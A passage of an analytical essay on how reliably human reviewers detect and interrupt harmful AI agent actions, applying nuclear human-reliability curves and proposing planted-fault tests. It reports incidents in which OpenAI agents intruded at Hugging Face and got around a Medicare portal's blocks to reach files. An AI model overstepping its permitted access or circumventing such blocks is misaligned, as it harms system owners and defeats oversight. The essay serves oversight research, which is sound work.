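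Hugging Face detected the intrusion after a language model sorted its security signals and several of them together revealed the attack. The company then used AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. A person who spent ten seconds on each event would have needed about 47 hours. Because the intrusion had run over a weekend, Hugging Face also changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Response time depends on staffing as well as thinking, but the simulator data behind the curves leave out staffing because the crew is always in the room.

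### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it got into files on a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The date comes from Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

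OpenAI became aware of the access in August, during a review of its agents' activity begun partly because of the July intrusion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. That was 44 to 74 days after the access. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, and the agency that runs the portal reported it to the national cyber authority five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays in Canberra as well.

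The Australian side had a cue on the first day, when the portal blocked the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks, according to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Nobody seems to have acted on the blocked requests, and the government's investigation will examine why its systems did not detect the access (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

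### The times side by side

| Event | Action began | First usable cue | Someone understood | Someone stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 9:30 a.m. | 8:01 a.m., in unread e-mails | Minute unknown | About 10:15 a.m. |
| Lion Air, flight before the crash | First automatic input | Within seconds | After several inputs | When the captain switched off the motor |
| Lion Air 610 | First automatic input | Within seconds | No record of it | Never |
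| Ethiopian 302 | First automatic input | Within seconds | After the second input | Soon after that, but the inputs resumed about 27 seconds before impact |
| Hugging Face intrusion, seen from OpenAI | 11 July | 27 June, from earlier activity | 20 July | From 19 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 18 June, in refused requests | August | No record |

In two of these events the cue came before the harm. At Knight, staff had 89 minutes after the e-mails to prevent the loss entirely. An analyst who started the clock at the first bad order would miss this period.

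The next table gives the probability, on Swain's curve, that a team still has no diagnosis after each interval. Values between those in his table are interpolations. His rules prescribe the upper bound for people who have not trained for the event, so it fits Knight's staff and OpenAI's responders better than the median does.

| Interval | Length | Swain's median | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
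| Lion Air 610, first automatic input to the end | About 8 minutes | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Knight, market opening to the last orders | 45 minutes | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| Knight, first e-mail to the last orders | 134 minutes | 0.00006 | 0.002 |
| OpenAI, alert of 19 July to the first stop | 334 minutes | 0.00003 | 0.0009 |
| OpenAI, alert of 27 June to the first stop | 22 days | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.0003 |

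The Medicare portal has no row because OpenAI had no known cue from which to start timing. Lion Air 610's interval is unremarkable, since the curve predicts that about one trained crew in eight would still have no diagnosis at that point. The other intervals look much worse. If Knight's staff took the whole 45 minutes, about one team in 4,000 would take that long on the median curve.

### Why the accidents do not refute the curve

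Suppose that under a rival curve, one team in ten still has no diagnosis after 45 minutes. If someone had picked one software fault at random from all those that brokers suffered that year, and it had gone undiagnosed for 45 minutes, that single observation would favour the rival curve by nearly 400 to 1.

But Knight is famous because the fault lasted 45 minutes and nearly destroyed the firm. A broker that disconnects a faulty server after three minutes does not end up in an SEC order. Under either curve, a case chosen for its long delay will have a long delay, so Knight does not favour either. If brokers had 4,000 such faults in a decade, we would expect about one like Knight's under Swain's median.

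To test the curve we would need a complete log of such faults, including the ones that staff caught at once. The SEC's order mentions only one other at Knight. In October 2011 a trading desk used leftover test data to generate prices on a Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The order does not record how long the firm took to notice.

OpenAI's missed signals are harder to excuse in this way. If the signals of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July had been independent chances to stop the agents, each with a failure probability of 0.0001, the chance of missing all three would have been one in a trillion. They probably weren't independent, because the responders worked for the same company and, in June and July, were apparently looking at the same kind of activity with the same idea of what it was. THERP allows for this kind of dependence among people who work together, whereas a time-reliability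 curve assumes that people will take a fresh look as time passes.

### Agents at work, without an accident

Accident records describe the worst cases, so what happens in ordinary runs matters too. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed agent runs, many of which contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88 per cent of the runs with such evidence, no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in 31 per cent of all 95 runs, but none of the responses removed the fault. The runs come from public test collections, and the agents mostly had only one another to rely on, so the figures show how rarely a multi-agent system corrects itself, not how often people would step in.

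The collections contain one sign of how well people locate mistakes. For 88 of the runs, human labellers read the log and marked the step where the decisive mistake occurred. In 37 of these, Wang and colleagues' language model placed the origin of the fault earlier than the labellers did. The two measures differ slightly, because a mistake can begin before the step that settles the outcome, and the model may be wrong. Still, the labellers had the whole log and knew that the run had failed, while someone watching the run live would have had neither advantage.

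Stopping an agent may also not be enough. Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The calculation for interruption assumed that actions can be undone completely and without penalty, but these runs suggest that this is often false.

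The other difficulty is the volume of output. The 2026 port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, produced 535,496 lines in 11 days under one engineer. That is about 48,700 lines a day, or 101 a minute in an eight-hour day. In the coding experiment described earlier, participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on a short function even when they missed its defect. If each function has 20 lines (an invented figure), reviewing the whole port at that pace would take one person about 324 working days.

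No engineer with 11 days reads code that way, so a review window per line or per function is meaningless here. With a port, unlike with most software, people can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The engineer's task is then to choose the comparisons and interpret the differences. The response-time data in earlier sections do not cover that work, and its main risk is probably a defect that no comparison exposes.

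### The actions nobody noticed

The tables leave out harmful actions that nobody has noticed yet, because these have no delay to record. This makes people look faster at noticing than they are.

A hypothetical company shows how large this effect can be. Its agents do one harmful thing a day for 100 days, and people notice each one after a delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 days. On day 100, an auditor collects all the known cases. There will be about 37, with an average delay of about 28 days. From these cases alone, the auditor cannot tell that about 63 others exist, or that the true average delay is more than three times as long. Cases with long delays are missing because people have not noticed them yet.

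Using an exponential distribution also means assuming that people eventually notice everything. Some harm, such as a trading loss, is hard to miss because the money is gone and the accounts have to balance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so people may never notice unless someone checks the logs. OpenAI found the Medicare access in a search it might not have made without the Hugging Face intrusion, and it found the link to that intrusion partly because Hugging Face had noticed first and published what it knew.

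Public records are missing the quickest responses as well as the slowest. When a person stops an agent after two seconds, nothing bad happens and nobody writes a report. A company could recover the quickest responses from its own logs if it kept every interruption and the reason for it. To find the slowest, someone would have to search a random sample of the actions that nobody had questioned.

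## Theory: which assumptions fail for AI review and how to measure a new curve

A company that logged every interruption could draw a time-reliability curve from its own reviewers. Whether it needs one depends on how well the control-room curves fit the work. Those curves rest on eight assumptions, some of which are doubtful even in a control room:

| Assumption behind the crew curves | Does it hold for AI review? | Can a designer restore it? |
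|---|---|---|
| A cue starts the clock | Often not | Yes, by holding actions or raising alarms |
| Physics fixes the time available | No | Yes, by holding actions |
| The scale is minutes | Not with fast agents | Yes, at a cost in delay |
| One event comes at a time | No | Yes, by capping each reviewer's load |
| A trained crew follows procedures | Rarely | Partly |
| The set of events is known | No | Partly, by limiting what the agent may do |
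| A response in time is a correct one | No | Very little |
| The thing supervised stays the same | No | Only between updates |

### What holding an action restores

A crew curve measures time from a signal that the crew is sure to notice. Finding that moment is hard even for nuclear analysts, and *An algorithm for evaluating time-related human reliability* (2021) reports that they lacked detailed guidelines for it. An agent's harmful action may produce no signal at all. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that the information must be available, that the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly, and that a cue helps only if it comes early enough before the failure.

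A designer can create a cue by pausing the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review step in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes. Many systems already stop often. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

The pause gives the clock a definite start but does not show which actions are harmful. A monitor that flags only suspicious actions gives a better cue, though its misses add to the reviewer's. If it flags 80 per cent of harmful actions and the reviewer fails to stop 12 per cent of those, the total miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 30 per cent.

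Someone also has to respond to the alarms. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that each week Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so the 50 are probably not a random sample.

A designer who holds an action for five minutes also knows exactly how much time is available. In the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* of 2022, analysts estimate that time from computer models of heat and water flow, or from simple arithmetic such as working out how fast the pumps empty a tank, and the result is always uncertain. Under interruption, the time available is unknown, because an outsider might open a leaked file within a minute or never.

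Whether a response takes minutes or seconds matters less than one might expect, because measuring time in multiples of the median seemed to work even for drivers who took over within seconds. But the drivers were making a practised movement, so their times are weak evidence about someone reading an unfamiliar command.

Holding is a poor answer when delay does harm, as when an agent should disconnect a computer that is sending out stolen data. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual article on AI in software security, proposes that an accountable person authorise such actions in advance, provided that the organisation can reverse them within a tolerable time. The agent then acts at once and people audit it later. Because the person decides before the incident, no time-reliability curve applies to that decision.

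### One event at a time

Swain's method allows for a second fault by adding ten minutes. A reviewer with a queue may fall behind and also change how carefully they work. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error and decides whether to check it. Every minute spent checking delays the rest of the queue, so when the queue is long, the reviewer requires a higher chance of error before checking and checks fewer drafts. If real reviewers behave like this, their response times will look shorter under heavy workloads, and they will miss more errors.

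*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar point about approval requests. Reviewing five hundred a day is a very different job from reviewing five, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve by habit.

A designer can restore the assumption by limiting the queue. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest capping each reviewer's load and slowing or pausing the agents when the load exceeds the cap. This gives up some of the agents' speed. Based on the earlier queue calculation, a strict target could mean a cap of about five actions an hour.

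### What design can only partly restore

*An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017), an earlier method in the same family as IDHEAS-ECA, assumes control-room crews who have trained together in set teams. Before estimating a probability, an analyst using the method checks whether the action is feasible, including whether there are enough people, cues, procedures and training. A lone reviewer with no procedure and no practice at spotting an agent's mistakes might well fail that check. The lowest error rates in IDHEAS-ECA also assume a team with peer checking and supervision. A company can train its reviewers, pair them and give them checklists, but a checklist covers only the mistakes its writer foresaw.

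An agent's failures are harder to foresee than a reactor's. A reactor risk study starts from a list of upsets, such as pipe breaks and power losses, and researchers can time crews on each. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the possible action sequences and failures of an agent, because developers build agents to be flexible and to work without step-by-step instructions. But a designer can list the actions an agent is allowed to take. A payment agent that can pay only approved suppliers, up to a fixed sum, can still go wrong in many ways, but its reviewer has far fewer kinds of harm to look for.

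The assumption that a timely response is correct fails in both settings. The Korean simulator records contained more misdiagnoses than late diagnoses, and in the puzzle experiment with AI advice every miss was a wrong judgement. With agents, the correct response may itself be unclear. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement between reviewers on how risky 125 agent actions were (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). For a yes-or-no question with half the answers yes, that kappa would mean two reviewers agreed about 76 per cent of the time. A miss rate measured against one person's labels would then count many honest disagreements as misses.

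Finally, a reactor changes slowly, so timings from its simulator stay useful for years, but an agent can change whenever its developer updates the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, justify how long it stays valid and state what behaviour would invalidate it. Developers are working to add some of the capabilities that could undermine the case. A miss rate measured on an earlier version of an agent needs the same expiry conditions.

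### Two terms in IDHEAS-ECA

IDHEAS-ECA keeps lateness and mistakes apart:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt).

Pt is the probability that people working at a normal pace need more time than they have. Pc is the probability that, even with enough time, they fail through a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating with another team. Time pressure raises Pc but does not change Pt, which fits what happened to the puzzle solvers under a countdown.

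To find Pc, the analyst starts each possible kind of mistake from a base probability. It depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is, three conditions that may all be unfavourable for someone reviewing an agent. Up to 17 other conditions then add to it:

P(mistake) = base × (1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + ...),

where each w is the factor by which one condition raises the error rate. With a base of 0.01 and weights of 3 and 5, the result is 0.07. Multiplying the weights, as several older methods do, would give 0.15.

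The analyst may divide the result by a recovery factor if people have a real chance to correct the mistake. They need a way back to the point of failure, a cue that something is wrong, a person responsible for watching for that cue, and enough time left. The same conditions apply to interrupting an AI agent. For example, there is no way back once a confidential message has reached an outsider.

For Pt, the NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had found to fit completion times from EPRI's experiments better than exponential, Weibull or truncated normal distributions. Analysts without timings may estimate a range instead. In one illustration, half of all crews finish a job in 30 minutes and 95 per cent finish in 40, which implies a sigma of only 0.17. If 60 minutes are available, the probability of a late response is about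 0.00004, compared with 0.11 for EPRI's average sigma of 0.57. The job in the illustration is setting up a portable generator, and the time it takes may vary less than the time for a diagnosis. But a designer who guesses times for a "typical" and a "slow" reviewer could easily choose a similarly narrow range and badly underestimate the probability of a late response.

The NRC intends the method for any engineered system in which people have a role. An analyst could therefore already apply it to the reviewer of an AI agent, but the estimate would be based on error rates from other tasks.

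### Accuracy that levels off

IDHEAS-ECA treats time as either sufficient or not, with an adjustment for pressure. Psychologists use speed-accuracy experiments to measure how accuracy changes between those extremes. Participants make a judgment, such as whether they have seen a word before, and must answer when a tone sounds. The experimenter varies the delay before the tone and plots accuracy against it. Wayne Wickelgren argued for this design in a 1977 paper, *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff and Information Processing Dynamics*. He objected that people in ordinary response-time experiments are nearly always right, and that when accuracy is nearly perfect, a tiny change in errors can go with a large change in speed.

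A common formula for the result is

d′(t) = λ × (1 − exp(−β × (t − δ))) for t greater than δ, and 0 before that.

Here d′ measures how well people tell two kinds of item apart. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the typical evidence from each kind. Accuracy stays at chance until time δ, then climbs at rate β towards a ceiling λ.

The experiments behind such curves mostly involve judgements of a few seconds or less, so applying the curves to the review of an agent is speculative. In an invented example, δ is 10 seconds, accuracy approaches a ceiling of 2.17 with a time constant of 40 seconds (so β is 1/40), and the reviewer mistakenly stops 5 per cent of harmless actions.

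| Review time | d′ | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0 | 95% |
| 30 s | 0.85 | 79% |
| 60 s | 1.55 | 54% |
| 120 s | 2.03 | 35% |
| 300 s | 2.17 | 30% |

The reviewer can still catch more faults at the ceiling by becoming more suspicious. Reducing misses from 30 to 10 per cent raises false alarms from 5 to 19 per cent, while reducing false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent raises misses from 30 to 56 per cent. Only a better display, better training or an easier kind of fault would reduce both error rates at once. A time-reliability curve leaves out false alarms, which matters little when the alarm is real but a great deal when nearly every action is harmless.

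### The invented reviewer with a ceiling

The reviewer in the earlier cost calculation never misjudged a harmful action. Now let that reviewer misjudge 30 per cent of harmful actions, however long the review. With q for this share, and the same symbols as before, the cost of a window of length t is

C(t) = c × t + L × (q + (1 − q) × P(T > t)).

The cost is lowest where L × (1 − q) × f(t) = c. This is the earlier condition with the expected loss reduced from $10 to $7, because an extra second can help only with actions that the reviewer would judge correctly. The best window falls from 139 to 121 seconds, and the total cost per action rises from $3.93 to $6.53. That total consists of $2.42 for the delay, $1.11 for lateness and $3.00 for wrong judgements, which no window can prevent.

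| Review window | Harmful actions stopped | Wrongly approved | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| 60 s | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 121 s | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| 306 s | 69% | 30% | 1% |

The 306-second window, which previously met a target of 1 per cent missed, now misses 31 per cent. Any fixed delay is worthwhile only if the expected loss from an unreviewed action is above about $3.40, up from $2.38 for the reviewer who never misjudged. Holding each action until the reviewer decides costs $4.53, nearly three times the earlier figure, but is still the better arrangement if there is no queue.

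The fixed 30 per cent is a simplification, and measurements are needed to find out how accuracy changes with time. If it rises, as in a speed-accuracy function, very short windows are worse than in this table, and the best window may be longer than 121 seconds.

### Proposals that compare review time with the window

Ghanem's article makes the most direct 2026 proposal. He defines an action's time-criticality as the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent reviewer needs. If the window is shorter than that time, reviewers cannot approve each action, and the organisation must either let the agent act within preset limits or not automate the action. To check whether reviewers have enough time, he would compare their median review time with the window and monitor the queue length.

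Comparing the window with the median review time is a sensible start, but a window equal to the median leaves half of all reviews unfinished. A designer should instead compare it with a time within which nearly all reviews finish, such as the 99th percentile, which was about five times the median for the invented reviewer.

Ghanem pairs time with other indicators, including how often reviewers catch seeded faults, how often they override the agent compared with its known error rate, and how quickly they can halt it in a drill. The override rate is useful because every company with an approval log already has it. If an agent errs in one action out of 100, a reviewer who catches every error has about one chance in 23,000 of approving 1,000 actions in a row. The article reports no experiment, and its prediction that auditing a sample catches more errors than approving everything at high volume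 remains untested.

Pistillo and colleagues want frontier AI companies to report such measures to the US government, including a "time-to-review-and-patch". An average would hide the slowest cases and leave out flags that are still open, so the companies should report how many open flags there are and how old they are.

### Measuring a curve for reviewers

Researchers could measure the curve directly by planting known faults among a reviewer's ordinary work and varying the time allowed. Whether the result is valid depends on several details of the experiment.

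The test software has to block a planted action whatever the reviewer decides, so that a miss does no damage. It also needs one button for objecting and another for "harmless", so that the log separates wrong judgements from late responses. In a plain timed veto the reviewer presses only to object, and silence may mean either "harmless" or "still reading". The log should record when the action appeared, when the reviewer opened it, when they decided and how many other actions were waiting.

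If a 60-second window closes before a reviewer decides, the analyst still knows that the response time exceeds 60 seconds. Statisticians call such a time censored. In the likelihood used to fit the curve, each finished review contributes the density f(t) at its recorded time, and each unfinished one contributes P(T > 60). Dropping the unfinished reviews would make the estimated response times much too short. The invented reviewer has a median response time of 60 seconds and so finishes only half of the reviews in the window, and the median of that half is 37 seconds.

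This correction works only within one window. Drivers took longer when they had more time, and reviewers may do the same, so the curve fitted to the 60-second group is a poor guide to a 300-second window. The experimenter should assign windows at random (for example, 30, 60, 120 and 300 seconds), show reviewers the countdown they will see at work, and compare the groups. The experimenter can also compare judgements made with enough time against judgements made under the real workload, as Reid and colleagues suggest. The error rate with enough time estimates Pc without time pressure. The extra errors under load come from both lateness and haste, which the experimenter can separate using the two buttons.

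Most of the actions in the test should be harmless. If one action in 100 is harmful, and the reviewer stops 70 per cent of harmful actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones, about seven stops in eight are mistakes. Staff may start to ignore the reviewer as a result, and a manager who saw only the catch rate would not know why.

Different faults need separate curves, because participants in the coding experiment fixed some silent defects far more often than others. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than the agent's own. To correct for this, Ghanem divides the miss rate on the agent's own faults by the miss rate on independently planted ones. If reviewers miss 10 per cent of planted faults and 20 per cent of the agent's, the ratio is 2, and the planted faults understate the miss rate on the agent's faults by half. Estimating the ratio requires a thorough later check of a sample of the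 agent's work, because nobody knows in advance where its faults are.

### How many faults

If reviewers catch all of n planted faults, the data rule out a miss rate of p with 95 per cent confidence when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For 1 per cent this gives n = 299. The table assumes that one item in 100 contains a fault and that a review takes the invented reviewer's average of 77 seconds:

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss | Working days for one reviewer, with no misses |
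|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 8 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 800 |

These are minimum numbers. Reviewers with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the target, would catch all 299 faults only 22 per cent of the time. To pass about three times in four, they would need a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent.

Sharing the work among reviewers finishes the study sooner but weakens the evidence, because one person's misses tend to resemble each other. If ten reviewers each see 30 faults, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 300 faults are worth roughly 122 independent ones. If the reviewers miss none, the study can rule out miss rates above about 2.4 per cent, rather than above 1 per cent as with 300 independent faults.

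The requirement applies separately to each kind of fault at the window the designer means to use, so five kinds would need 1,495 faults for the 1 per cent claim. Raising the share of faulty items would save time, but reviewers who meet a fault in every tenth item are likely to be more alert than they would be at work. One compromise is to run most of the test with frequent faults and a smaller part at a realistic rate, to see how much the miss rate rises.

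Miss rates as high as those in the laboratory studies are easier to estimate. Measuring a rate of about 30 per cent to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 faults. If its reviewers perform like the participants in the experiments with AI advice and coding agents, a company might learn within its first 50 faults that they miss far more than 1 per cent.

### After the model changes

Ghanem recommends measuring again after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning. A company that updated its agent every quarter would have about 65 working days between updates, fewer than the 80 one reviewer would need for the 1 per cent test.

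The test is still worth running when an agent improves only slightly. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

Some of the old curve may still apply after the agent is updated. Response times depend largely on the reviewers and the screen, so they may hardly change if the agent's requests keep the same length and layout. Wrong judgements depend on what kinds of mistake the agent makes and how convincing they look. An update may change both, so any new test should measure wrong judgements first.

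A short check after each update could start with 59 planted faults, which is enough to rule out a 5 per cent miss rate if reviewers catch them all. Sixteen reviewers could finish it in about a day. Reviewers whose miss rate is still 1 per cent would miss at least one of the 59 about 45 per cent of the time, so a single miss should lead to more testing before anyone concludes that the update has made oversight worse.
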